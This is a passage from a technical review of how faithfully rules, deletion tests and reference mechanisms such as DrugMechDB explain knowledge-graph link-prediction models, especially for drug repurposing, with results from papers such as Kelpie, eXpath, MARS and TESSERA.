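| Maximum | 0.321 | 0.477 |
| Maximum, ties broken by the next-best rules | 0.331 | 0.566 |
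| Noisy-or, all rules | 0.333 | 0.456 |
| Noisy-or, top five rules | 0.347 | 0.560 |

Breaking ties raised the MRR on YAGO3-10 by 0.089, so the second or third rule must often have decided the ranking on that graph. Even when a method seems to use only the top rule, a complete explanation may need to include several rules and how they are combined.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers and updates the lists in layers. In each layer, the network multiplies the lists of a node's neighbours by weights that depend on the relation, then adds up the results. In one popular version, the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), the weights can be negative, so adding a fact to the graph can lower a prediction's score. By contrast, once the body of an ordinary rule holds, its head follows whatever else the graph contains.

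Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, used this difference to prove that certain networks have no sound rules. For each output of a trained network, they searched for a pattern of extra facts that lowers the score without limit as more copies are attached. If such a pattern exists, every rule for that output is unsound. When enough copies are attached to any graph in which the rule's body holds, the rule still derives its head, but the network no longer predicts it.

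Morris and colleagues trained two-layer R-GCNs on three standard benchmarks and on graphs to which they had added the consequences of known rules. They designed one of these graphs, WN-superhier, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. Most of its answers followed from rules of the form "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)". The R-GCN was 99.66% accurate on this graph, but it had no sound rules, and neither did the R-GCNs in the other experiments.

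This result is less damning than it sounds, because soundness covers every possible graph, including graphs with huge numbers of odd attachments that no real dataset would contain. The network may well follow the simple rules on nearly all realistic graphs, which would explain its accuracy. Morris and colleagues propose studying more relaxed definitions of soundness. They used a version of the R-GCN that adds up a node's neighbours without dividing by their number. The proof relies on that sum growing without limit, so it doesn't carry over directly to versions that take an average. Still, the experiment shows that near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee even one rule that always holds for the model.

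The remedy is to set any negative weights to zero after each training step, which makes the network monotonic, meaning that adding facts can never remove a prediction. On WN-superhier, the monotonic network was 99.67% accurate, and 98% of the planted rules were sound for it. Monotonicity is a drawback when the data contain exceptions. Morris and colleagues built another graph that mixed simple rules with rules of the form "R(x, y) implies T(x, y), unless y has an S edge". They also tried intermediate networks, in which they set enough small weights to zero to make more than a chosen share of the outputs monotonic.

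| Restriction | Accuracy | Planted rules without exceptions that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 25% of outputs monotonic | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% of outputs monotonic | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

A drug may inhibit one protein that drives a disease and activate another that also drives it. In Drug2ways, the second path counts against the first, but in a monotonic network an extra path can never count against a prediction. Monotonic networks are therefore a poor fit for signed mechanisms, even though they are easy to translate into ordinary rules.

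The 2024 networks also could predict a new link only between two entities that already shared an edge, a limitation that matters for drug repurposing. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removed this limitation by adding a scoring function, which takes the lists of any two nodes and returns a score for each relation. Some scoring functions, such as RESCAL, only multiply and add, so they are monotonic if their weights are not negative. Others, such as TransE, subtract one node's list from the other's and can't be made monotonic.

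Monotonicity also makes it easy to check whether a rule is sound. To check the protein rule, one builds a graph with one drug, one protein, one disease and the two edges in the rule's body, then runs the network on it. If the network predicts that the drug treats the disease, it will make the same prediction in every larger graph that contains this pattern. A full check repeats the test with some of the entities merged, because different variables in a rule can stand for the same entity.

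Morris and colleagues trained two-layer networks with four scoring functions on six graphs. The table gives the results for RESCAL when each node takes the maximum over its neighbours instead of the sum. The first three graphs are standard benchmarks, and the other three contain planted rules.

| Graph | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, monotonic | Sound one-edge rules, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
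| FB237v1 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 of 162,000 |
| NELLv1 | 58.9% | 70.6% | 144 of 980 |
| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% | 95.8% | 52 of 405 |
| WN-hier | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 of 605 |
| WN-sym | 96.1% | 94.3% | 42 of 605 |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31 of 605 |

The restriction lowered scores by two to five percentage points on the graphs with planted rules and seemed to raise them on the benchmarks. The large gain on FB237v1 may be due more to thresholds than to reasoning. The standard model found 96.5% of the true facts there, but only 55% of the facts it accepted were true, which suggests its threshold was too low for the test data. On the validation data, the standard model scored much higher than the monotonic one (0.96 against 0.61) on a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Morris and colleagues suggest that the standard models overfitted.

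A large number of sound rules does not indicate quality either, because any rule is sound for a model that predicts everything. With another scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 possible one-edge rules were sound on NELLv1, but the model accepted nearly every candidate, true or false.

### Faithful rules can still be associative

A proof of faithfulness compares rules with a model, so it can't show that either describes a mechanism. The long rule for the nausea model is faithful on every possible graph, yet it is purely associative, since it recommends a drug for a disease because drugs with the same side effects treat that disease. In a medical example from Wang and colleagues, a faithful rule explains a model's diagnosis that Alice has flu by her fever, which is indicative of flu, and her contact with Bob, who has flu. The contact may be how Alice caught the flu, while the fever is only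 a sign of it, but the proof doesn't distinguish between the two conditions.

Nor does a sound mechanistic rule show that the model uses the mechanism. Morris and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a monotonic network takes the maximum over neighbours, a chain rule can be sound only if a looser rule is sound too. In the looser rule, the conditions on the two ends of the chain share no entity. For the protein rule, it might be

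treats(Drug, Disease) ← inhibits(Drug, Protein₁) ∧ drives(Protein₂, Disease)

Protein₁ and Protein₂ can be different proteins, so the rule pairs any drug that inhibits some protein with any disease that some protein drives. The network computes each node's list separately, and the lists don't record whether the drug and the disease are connected to the same protein. If the protein rule is sound for such a network, the network must correctly predict on the small graph that drug A treats X. It must also predict that A treats Y, although A inhibits P and only Q drives Y. A researcher who tested the protein rule would find it sound and could show the path through P beside the correct prediction, but the network would have made the same prediction if A had inhibited Q instead.

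## Deleting the facts in an explanation to see whether the prediction changes

A rule can be sound without being the reason for a particular prediction, as the last network showed. A more direct check is to change the facts in an explanation and see whether the prediction changes too.

### The necessary and sufficient tests

The necessity test removes the cited facts and checks whether the predicted answer falls in the ranking, as it should if the prediction needed them. The sufficiency test checks whether the cited facts are enough to produce the prediction. *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) defines versions of both tests for embedding models and introduces Kelpie, a program that searches for facts that pass them.

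In Kelpie, a necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts about an entity whose removal changes the model's top answer. Suppose a model predicts that Barack Obama is American. If removing his birthplace changes the answer, the prediction has a sensible basis, but if removing the fact that he is left-handed changes it, the model is probably relying on a spurious correlation.

Kelpie tests whether the facts cited in an explanation are sufficient for a prediction by copying them to other entities and checking whether the model then makes the same prediction about those entities. For example, if the model predicts that Xi Jinping is American after researchers add the false fact that he is president of the USA, that fact counts as sufficient. A more direct test would keep only the cited facts and delete the rest of the graph, but Lonardi and colleagues point out that an embedding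 model can hardly learn meaningful embeddings from two or three facts.

Copying works only for facts that mention the original entity. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of a model that places Paris in Europe because Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. The whole path explains the prediction, but the copying test can return only the first fact.

Suppose a model ranks disease X first for drug A, and the explanation is that A inhibits protein P and P drives X. The invented figures below give the rank of X after each change and retraining. For another drug, E, X starts at rank 40.

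| Change to the training graph | Rank of X before | Rank of X after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete both cited facts | 1 | 15 |
| Delete nothing, but retrain from a different random start | 1 | 2 |
| Delete two random facts from the whole graph | 1 | 2 |
| Delete one other "inhibits" edge of A and one other "drives" edge of X | 1 | 6 |
| Add the fact that E inhibits P | 40 | 4 |
| Add the fact that E inhibits a random protein | 40 | 31 |

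Deleting the cited facts lowers X to rank 15, a much larger fall than random deletions cause. Part of this fall comes from having fewer facts about A and X, since deleting two other facts about them lowers X to rank 6. The cited facts still matter more than the alternatives. A proper test would repeat these comparisons over many predictions and several random choices of facts to delete.

Published results also depend on which control is used. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) trained a program to select the edges that support the answers of NBFNet, a graph neural network. On WN18RR, NBFNet had an MRR of 0.455 when it could use only the 25 edges selected for each query, and an MRR near zero when the edges were picked at random from the whole graph. But edges from a random walk starting at the query's entity gave 0.384, and a walk that could also restart from NBFNet's own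 top two answers gave 0.457. A set of nearby edges can therefore pass a sufficiency test even if nobody has identified which of them the network uses.

The necessary test showed a clearer difference, but only for small explanations. When Kubo and colleagues deleted up to 100 edges per query, deleting the edges their program chose lowered the MRR more than deleting those chosen by any other method they compared. With 1,000 edges deleted, the MRR fell to 0.018 for the program and 0.017 for the simple random walk.

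### Deleting facts before or after training

Researchers can delete facts from the graph that a trained model uses, to test whether that model uses those facts when it answers. They can also delete the facts before training a new model, to test whether a model could have learned to make the prediction without them. The two tests can give different results.

| Falls with the model fixed? | Falls after retraining? | Likely interpretation |
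|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model used the facts, and training found no good substitute |
| Yes | No | The model used the facts, but a new model can learn another route |
| No | Yes | The facts helped the model learn, but it doesn't need them to answer |
| No | No | The facts are irrelevant, or other facts make up for their loss |

The outcome in the third row can occur when a known treatment serves as a training example. If an agent learned the side-effect rule partly from drug B's treatment of X, deleting that fact before training could change the agent's answers for many drugs, including those whose paths don't pass through B.

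A standard embedding model doesn't use the graph after training, so deleting a triple at that point doesn't change its predictions. Some systems instead edit the input to a fixed model. *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) represents a pair of entities by combining the embeddings of things they share, then leaves out one shared item at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. This avoids retraining, but the remaining embeddings were learned from a graph that contained the omitted item, so they may still carry information about it.

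Another problem with deleting facts while keeping the model fixed is that the model may never have been trained on a graph with missing edges. Kubo and colleagues deleted edges at random and measured the MRR of NBFNet and of a version trained with some edges missing.

| Edges deleted | NBFNet, FB15k-237 | NBFNet, NELL-995 | Trained with missing edges, NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.462 | 0.472 |
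| 10% | 0.402 | 0.130 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.364 |

On NELL-995, NBFNet lost most of its accuracy when a random tenth of the edges were deleted. The second version was nearly as accurate without them, so NBFNet's accuracy fell because the graph was unfamiliar, not because the missing edges contained most of the useful information. A large fall after deleting an explanation could have the same cause, so the test needs a control that deletes equally many edges. Using the second version for the test reduces the problem, but it is a different model and may depend on different facts.

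Retraining lets the model adapt to the altered graph, but it takes a lot of compute, and ranks vary between training runs even when the graph stays the same.

### Results for embedding models

Early methods of this kind came from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the training data to spoil a prediction. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used mined rules to choose the change. Their program finds rules that imply the model's prediction, takes the one with the highest confidence, and deletes or alters one of the facts that satisfy its body. It doesn't need access to the model's weights. They concluded, to their surprise, that symbolic methods can partly explain embedding models after training.

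*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) extended this approach. It considers rules with bodies of up to three edges and scores a fact higher if several high-confidence rules rely on it. It combines the rules' confidences using a weighted noisy-or and selects up to four facts to delete.

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues took 100 predictions that each model made well, deleted the chosen facts, and retrained the model. They did this for three embedding models on four graphs and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows how much of the original MRR was lost. "Rule attack" is the method from Betz and colleagues.

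| Method | Facts deleted | Average of all 12 settings | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | ComplEx, WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 1 | 38% | 24% | 48% |
| Rule attack | 1 | 49% | 17% | 68% |
| eXpath | 1 | 49% | 23% | 69% |
| Kelpie | Up to 4 | 59% | 43% | 89% |
| eXpath | Up to 4 | 66% | 45% | 89% |

eXpath's more elaborate rules gave almost no average advantage over the simpler rule attack when one fact was deleted. When four were deleted, eXpath did better than Kelpie on average, though not in every setting. Neither result shows that the embedding models apply the rules. The rules help locate facts that the models depend on, but a model could use those facts in some other way.

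One prediction was that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan. The rule attack used a rule that anime films come from Japan (confidence 0.846) and deleted the fact that *Porco Rosso* is an anime film, but the ranking didn't change. eXpath used a rule with lower confidence (0.669) and deleted the fact that the film is in Japanese, and the prediction lost 73% of its score. The rule with higher confidence therefore explained the model's prediction less well.

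Lonardi and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with ComplEx on FB15k-237, using 50 predictions that all started at rank 1.

| Method | Average facts deleted | Average fall in rank | Still at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Rule attack | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |

After the facts in Kelpie's longer explanations were deleted, nearly three-quarters of the answers still ranked first. Sun and colleagues found a 58% loss in Hits@1 for the same method, model and graph, compared with 28% here. They scored each fact twice, once with the first entity missing and once with the second, and chose predictions differently. Results from one set of predictions evidently don't transfer easily to another.

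Neither comparison includes random deletions, so it is hard to tell how much of each fall comes from the choice of facts. Sun and colleagues report that combining eXpath with Kelpie works better than either method alone. But they combine them by retraining with each explanation and keeping whichever result is worse for the model. This would tend to increase the measured effect even if the second explanation were random, because ranks vary between runs.

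### Substitutes for retraining

Retraining the full model for each of thousands of possible explanations is impractical. Kelpie instead makes a copy of the entity without the facts in question and trains only the copy's embedding. This shows how the entity's embedding depends on those facts but misses effects that spread through the other embeddings.

Research on making models forget suggests caution about deleting facts without retraining the model from scratch. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) examines programs that do this to embedding models. When ordinary training continued, the models recovered the deleted facts more fully than a model retrained without them did. A check made immediately after the deletion could not detect this. Deleting facts this way can therefore make a prediction disappear temporarily while leaving traces of those facts in the model.

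Other systems train a second model to imitate the first. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026), in *Hakken*, use a large model to predict undiscovered relationships in biomedicine, and a smaller graph neural network, the surrogate, to estimate how deletions would affect its scores. For a set of facts X, their necessity score is

necessity(X) = predictor's score − surrogate's score without X

Necessity is calculated by subtracting the surrogate's score without path X from the original predictor's score, so it includes the difference between the two models as well as the effect of deleting X. If the predictor's score is 0.80 and the surrogate gives 0.70 on the full graph and 0.68 without X, the necessity is 0.12, although deleting X changed the surrogate's score by only 0.02. The other 0.10 is the surrogate's error on the full graph. This error is the same for every candidate path, so it doesn't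 affect their ranking, but it can make an unimportant path look influential.

A deeper problem is that Besold and colleagues train the surrogate to match the predictor's scores on the complete graph, which doesn't teach it how the predictor would respond to missing facts. They acknowledge that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate is on altered graphs. A direct check would be to retrain the predictor without the selected facts for a small sample of predictions and compare the actual changes in score with the surrogate's estimates.

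### When a second model supplies the path

Hakken's predictor also uses sentences from research papers, 20 for each entity. If a prediction comes mainly from those sentences, no path in the graph is the reason for it, but the explanation program will still return the highest-scoring path.

The separation between prediction and explanation is more obvious in KGML-xDTD, a drug-repurposing system described in *Explainable drug repurposing via path-based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2023). It predicts treatments with embeddings and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. An agent then searches the graph for a path from the drug to the disease, guided by example paths that experts chose because they can explain why a drug works. This training teaches the agent to find paths that experts would consider good explanations, but doesn't require it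 to find the facts that the random forest relied on.

Filtering can create a similar gap. In *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery using knowledge graphs*, Sudhahar and colleagues (2024) automatically select the paths most relevant to a disease's biology. Their filter removed 85% of the paths for cystic fibrosis and 95% for Parkinson's disease. This makes the evidence much easier to read, but a discarded path may have contributed as much to the prediction as the ones that remain.

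These paths can still be useful to a biologist, who can check each step, look for the same proteins in patient data, or choose an experiment that would reveal whether the drug acts that way. For these uses, it matters little which program found the path. But it would be a mistake to treat the path as the predictor's reason and trust the predictor more because that reason seems good. The existence of a path is also weak evidence, since Rivas-Barragan and colleagues found short directed paths from most drugs to cystic fibrosis or related traits.

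A confirmed prediction doesn't validate the path given to explain it. Biologists chose three of Hakken's predictions for laboratory testing, and experiments confirmed two of them: that the gene TP53 affects the expression of BAMBI, and that the enzyme RAF1 affects the expression of TNF. The experiments tested only the predicted links, so the intermediate steps in the explanations could still be wrong. To find out whether a predictor such as the random forest in KGML-xDTD depends on the facts in a path, researchers would have to delete those facts, rebuild the embeddings, retrain the predictor and see whether its score falls.

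### Models that keep their accuracy on altered graphs

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, altered whole graphs rather than deleting a few facts. They studied models that use a knowledge graph to help answer common-sense questions or recommend products. They changed relations and moved or deleted edges until the graphs differed greatly from the originals in meaning and structure, yet the models largely kept their accuracy.

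An explanation drawn from one of these altered graphs could pair a correct answer with a false or meaningless path. The original graph would supply a more sensible path, but the models' accuracy didn't depend on it. A sensible path from an accurate model is therefore poor evidence that the model needs the facts in that path.

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so the result doesn't show that every prediction ignored the graph. These models also had other inputs, such as the wording of a question or a customer's past choices. A path-walking agent has no such input and can't reach an answer without edges. But it can still predict well from false edges, as MARS and PoLo did on the shuffled MoA-net, if node degree is enough to guide it.

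### Redundant paths and changed degrees

A prediction may stay the same after the facts in its explanation are deleted because the model can reach the same answer from other facts. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The rule attack deleted the fact that the second film is the third one's prequel, but the ranking didn't change. The graph still contained the same information, since it also listed the third film as the second one's sequel. Deleting four facts chosen by eXpath removed nearly all of the prediction's score.

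*From Latent to Lucid* (2024), which presents another explanation program, equates faithfulness with passing the necessary test. By that standard, an explanation fails whenever the model has another path to the same prediction, even if the model used the cited path. The sufficient test helps here because two paths that can each produce the prediction will both pass it, whereas they pass the necessary test only when researchers delete them together.

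Testing every combination of paths quickly becomes impractical. REx finds about 12 relevant paths for each treatment on Hetionet, and 12 paths form 66 pairs and 4,095 possible sets. A reasonable compromise is to delete each path alone, then all the paths that share a metapath, and then all 12.

Deletion also changes node degrees. Removing nausea from the small graph removes one edge from each of the four drugs, leaving drug D with only one. A model that relies on degree could change its ranking even if it never used the drugs' shared side effect. Conversely, deleting one edge from a hub may not change the ranking even if the model used that edge, because the hub has so many others. Sun and colleagues found that deleting facts about the predicted entity, which is often a hub such as "New York", usually had less effect than deleting facts about the entity in the query. With the embedding model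 TransE on WN18RR, deleting one fact about the predicted entity slightly improved the MRR, while deleting one about the query entity lowered it by 60%.

Swapping edges, as XSwap does, avoids changing the degrees. In the small graph, one swap would make A inhibit Q and C inhibit P.

The swap also exposes a mistake that deletion can miss. Suppose a network follows the looser version of the protein rule, which lets the two proteins differ. Deleting either "A inhibits P" or "P drives X" would end the prediction that A treats X, so both facts would pass the test for necessity. After the swap, the network would still predict that A treats X, because it doesn't require the two facts to involve the same protein.

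### Testing a path-walking agent

An agent such as PoLo's uses the graph when it answers, so researchers can delete facts with its policy fixed. In the earlier ranking example, the agent went from A to nausea with probability 0.6 and to P with probability 0.3, which left 0.1 for staying put. Deleting an edge removes it from the softmax, and the remaining choices share its probability in proportion. Counting only the three paths in that example, the results are:

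| Deleted fact | Best path to Y | Best path to X | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.22 | Y |
| A causes nausea | None | 0.54 | X |
| A inhibits P | 0.39 | 0.15 | Y |

The first deletion shows that Y depended on the step to nausea. It also more than doubles the probability of the path to X, although nothing about P has changed. The second deletion removes the best path to X, but X stays in second place because the agent can still reach it through nausea and drug B. Ranks alone would show no effect, so the test results should also include the path probabilities.

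Keeping only the edges on a path is a poor way to test whether the path is sufficient for an agent's prediction. The agent will probably follow the path because it has almost no other edges to take, and the disease at the end will rank first because it is the only one left. Adding the same fact to other drugs is more informative. If adding "inhibits protein P" to many drugs makes the agent rank disease X higher for them, and adding "inhibits" edges to a random protein of similar degree does not, then the agent's policy responds to that fact.

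Researchers can also apply these tests to a whole pattern. To see how much PoLo relies on side effects, they could delete every "causes" edge from Hetionet and run the trained agent again, whereas removing the side-effect rule from the reward would leave those edges in place. But the deletion would remove most of the compounds' edges, making the graph very different from the one the agent was trained on. Training the agent with action dropout, which hides random edges at each step, should make it less sensitive to this change.

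Shuffling the "causes" edges while keeping the policy fixed would disrupt the agent less, because it could still follow its usual kind of path. If it ranked diseases just as well, its accuracy didn't depend on the real side effects. If its accuracy fell, researchers could retrain it on the shuffled graph to see whether it can learn to rank diseases as well without them.

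## Checking explanations against experts and known drug mechanisms

Deleting facts can show that a prediction depends on them, but not that they are a good reason for it. To judge the reason, researchers either ask people to rate it, which measures plausibility, or compare it with a mechanism that experts have already documented, which measures mechanistic correctness to the extent that the experts are right.

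Neither comparison measures faithfulness, because a path gets the same score whether or not the model used it.

### How annotators scored rules

Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for how plausible paths are on a general-knowledge graph in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* They labelled paths by hand and found more than 60% of them unreasonable. In one case, a model correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path went through Los Angeles. Natural causes are the most common manner of death, so a path through almost any group of people would tend to lead to that answer.

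For each test fact, Lv and colleagues searched for every path of up to three edges, which gave about 16 million paths. These were too many to rate, so they removed the entities, which reduced the paths to 96,019 rules. Of these, they selected the 15,458 with an AnyBURL confidence of at least 0.01 for rating. Annotators rated up to ten example paths per rule as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and the rule's score is the average. The other 80,561 rules each got a fixed score of 0.005 or 0.069, based on samples of 500 rules.

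A rule inferring that a film's cast includes its producer's spouse scored 0. Another rule infers that musicians play the instrument their occupation uses. Annotators gave 1 to the path from Sheryl Crow through "guitarist" to "guitar" but only 0.5 to the same path for Carly Simon, so the ratings contain some noise.

A model's score is the product of two numbers:

global interpretability = path recall × local interpretability

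Path recall is the share of test facts for which the model finds any path to the right answer. Local interpretability is the average rating of the model's highest-scoring path to each of those answers. The table gives selected results as percentages. It shows the versions of MultiHop (the agent from Lin and colleagues) and RuleGuider that use the embedding model DistMult.

| Model | Hits@1 | Path recall | Local interpretability | Global interpretability |
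|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| MultiHop | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| RuleGuider | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Neural LP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Upper bound | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The upper bound comes from choosing the highest-rated path for every fact. It is far below 100 because many facts have no reasonable path in the graph. RuleGuider, the best multi-hop model, is 51.7% below this bound (30.6 against 63.4). AnyBURL is 40% below it and also has the highest Hits@1.

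Local interpretability is misleading by itself, as Neural LP's results show. Its few paths are very plausible, but it gives a path for only 10.2% of the test facts. It ranks the right answer in the top ten for 30.6%, so many of its correct answers have no path to explain them. This fits the earlier finding that the rules extracted from Neural LP cover only a small share of its predictions.

RuleGuider builds on MultiHop by adding the confidence of AnyBURL's rules to the reward, much as PoLo rewards listed rules. Lv and colleagues tested it with three embedding models. Local interpretability rose by three to five points with each model, but Hits@1 fell with two of them. Rewarding rules can therefore make an agent's paths somewhat more plausible, though sometimes with a lower Hits@1.

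The benchmark might have favoured AnyBURL, because the rules the annotators rated came from AnyBURL. To check, Lv and colleagues had annotators directly rate about 300 paths from each model. AnyBURL's lead over RuleGuider shrank from 7.4 points to 5.8, and MINERVA's score rose from 19.8 to 25.3. The benchmark's flat scores had therefore underrated some agents, but AnyBURL still scored highest. Using AnyBURL's confidence scores instead of the annotators' ratings worked much worse, and gave MINERVA only 5.4.

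All the models in this comparison date from 2020 or earlier, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. Later researchers have made more use of the ratings and the method than of the ranking. *SQUIRE* (2022) used the same three-point scale to judge whether paths on FB15k-237 would convince a human, and its model scored higher than MINERVA and MultiHop. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* (2025) used the annotations to compare sets of mined rules. By its criteria, only 5.07% of AnyBURL's 116,938 rules were high-confidence. Edwards and colleagues cited the benchmark as a reason to check MINERVA's biomedical paths for biological relevance.

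### DrugMechDB as a reference

Annotators can judge a path about guitarists from general knowledge, but they need a specialist or a reference to judge one about proteins. *DrugMechDB* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023) provides a reference database of 5,666 paths that explain 4,583 uses of 1,580 drugs. Curators wrote the paths from descriptions in sources such as DrugBank and review articles, and put the steps in order of cause and effect. A drug that works in several ways at once has a branching path.

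The curators also had to decide how much detail to include. Their instructions were to drop information that added little and to merge related concepts into one. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can be subjective. They also warn that the literature may describe several possible mechanisms for one drug, so a path that differs from the curated one could still be right.

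A system may also fail to match a known mechanism because its graph lacks the necessary edges. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues compared DrugMechDB with MechRepoNet, a large graph that combines 18 data sources. MechRepoNet contained 61% of DrugMechDB's curated links between drugs and proteins but only about 2% of those between two proteins. An agent on that graph could often find a drug's target but have no way to reproduce the next step.

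Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the path-finding agent in their system, *KGML-xDTD*, on a graph with 3.7 million nodes. They counted a three-edge path as correct if all four of its nodes appeared in the curated path, whatever the relations between them. Even by this lenient test, only 472 of the 3,327 drug–disease pairs then in DrugMechDB had a correct path anywhere in the graph. Among the test pairs with a correct path, the agent ranked one first 5.9% of the time and in the top 100 61.3% of the time. When it was trained without expert-like example paths, it ranked a correct path first only 0.8% of the time.

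### The 33 mechanisms that MARS recovered

MARS did much better on a much smaller, pruned graph. DrugMechDB has a known mechanism for 48 of the drug–process links in MoA-net, and 33 of these links remained in the pruned graph's test set. DeLong and colleagues report that two-hop MARS, which also had the best scores on this graph, recovered the correct mechanism for all 33.

One of these mechanisms explains how norethisterone treats heavy menstrual bleeding:

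norethisterone –upregulates→ progesterone receptor –interacts→ gonadotropin-releasing hormone –participates→ luteinizing hormone secretion

Another explains how dexamethasone acetate treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer:

dexamethasone acetate –upregulates→ glucocorticoid receptor –interacts→ annexin A1 –interacts→ phospholipase –participates→ leukotriene biosynthesis

MINERVA did not connect the drug to the process in these longer cases. The second path is particularly encouraging because it has two consecutive protein interactions, which the agents had tended to avoid on the full graph.

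However, the trimming program had already removed every test link without a directed path of at most four edges. If the 15 missing pairs counted as failures, the recovery rate would be 69%. DeLong and colleagues also chose the four-edge limit by looking at mechanisms in DrugMechDB, so the database they used as a reference slightly influenced the system's design.

The trimmed graph also has few wrong paths to choose from. On average, a drug there has about 13 chains of one protein, 14 of two and 15 of three. A protein has about 0.5 edges to processes, so these 42 chains lead to about 20 complete paths spread over 86 processes, or roughly one directed path for every four drug–process pairs. The edges aren't spread evenly, and well-studied drugs probably have more paths. Still, a surviving pair may have only one or two paths, and then any agent that reached the right process by a directed path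 would probably find the known mechanism.

DeLong and colleagues judged matches by comparing the sequence of drugs, proteins and processes. If they compared the particular proteins, as the two examples suggest, the test is fairly strict about the route. But it doesn't test whether each effect is positive or negative, since "interacts" doesn't specify this. MARS also makes 50 attempts at each test query and records every successful path. It is unclear whether the matching path had to be the most probable one or could be any of those recorded.

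Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Theseus in the Graph*, use a more graded comparison for agents that answer questions by walking through a graph. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's path into the reference path. For example, "upregulates, participates" is one insertion away from the relations in the norethisterone path. As baselines, they also measure how well random walks and the shortest path to the correct answer agree with the reference. The same two baselines would show how much of MARS's perfect score comes from the trimmed graph. If the shortest directed path matched the curated mechanism for 30 of the 33 pairs, recovering all 33 would reveal little about what the agent had learned.

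### Searching for a mechanism with language models

MARS has to predict the process and find the mechanism. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) introduces TESSERA, which only has to find the mechanism. A user supplies a drug and a disease it treats, and TESSERA searches for paths that explain why the treatment works. These explanations don't describe any predictor's reasoning. If another model had proposed the treatment, TESSERA's explanation would be the same regardless of how that model reached its prediction.

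The search builds a tree of partial paths that start at the drug. At each node, a language model ranks the available edges, and the ranking becomes a prior probability P for each edge. The search then follows the edge with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits to all edges) / (1 + visits to this edge)

where Q is the average score of the paths tried through that edge so far and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried one edge nine times (P = 0.6, Q = 0.3) and another edge never (P = 0.2, Q = 0). The first edge gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.48 and the second gets 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.60, so the search tries the second.

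When the search reaches a new partial path, a language model scores it from −1 to 1 against competing paths, and every edge on the path shares in the score. The final explanation combines all the paths that reached the disease. Every step in the explanation is an edge in the graph, because the language model never writes a mechanism itself.

Jakhar and colleagues first tested TESSERA on a graph made by merging the mechanisms in DrugMechDB. They used 15 drug–disease pairs and ran each pair with three language models as the scorer. In the table, precision is the share of TESSERA's output that is also in the curated mechanism, and recall is the share of the curated mechanism that TESSERA found.

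| What is compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Edges | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Complete paths, counting only those that stay within the curated nodes | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Complete paths, counting all | 0.27 | 0.33 |

TESSERA usually finds the right entities but often connects them differently from the curated mechanism. Its precision for complete paths is 0.27 if a path through an uncurated node counts as an error and 0.84 if it doesn't. The blood-pressure drug benazepril shows why it is difficult to decide whether to count such paths as errors. Both the curated path and TESSERA's begin with the drug's active form inhibiting the enzyme ACE, which lowers angiotensin II. The curated path then continues through sodium absorption and water retention in the kidney, while TESSERA's goes through the secretion of aldosterone. TESSERA also adds "hypertension" as a step before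 "hypertensive disorder". It scores zero for exact paths on this drug, although a pharmacologist would recognize most of its explanation.

The merged graph made this test easier than a real search. Every edge came from some drug's curated mechanism, so no side-effect edges could lead the search towards an associative path, and the average node had only two outgoing edges.

The second graph, the Multiscale Interactome, is much denser, with 921,953 edges, but does not include reference mechanisms. Three language models rated each explanation from 1 to 5, using entries from DrugBank and DrugMechDB for guidance. Median ratings were between 3.7 and 3.9 for biological plausibility and between 2.3 and 2.5 for conciseness. The three models' ratings agreed closely. But the same models had scored paths during the search, so the search may have favored explanations that these particular models rate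 highly. Ratings from pharmacologists would be a better test.

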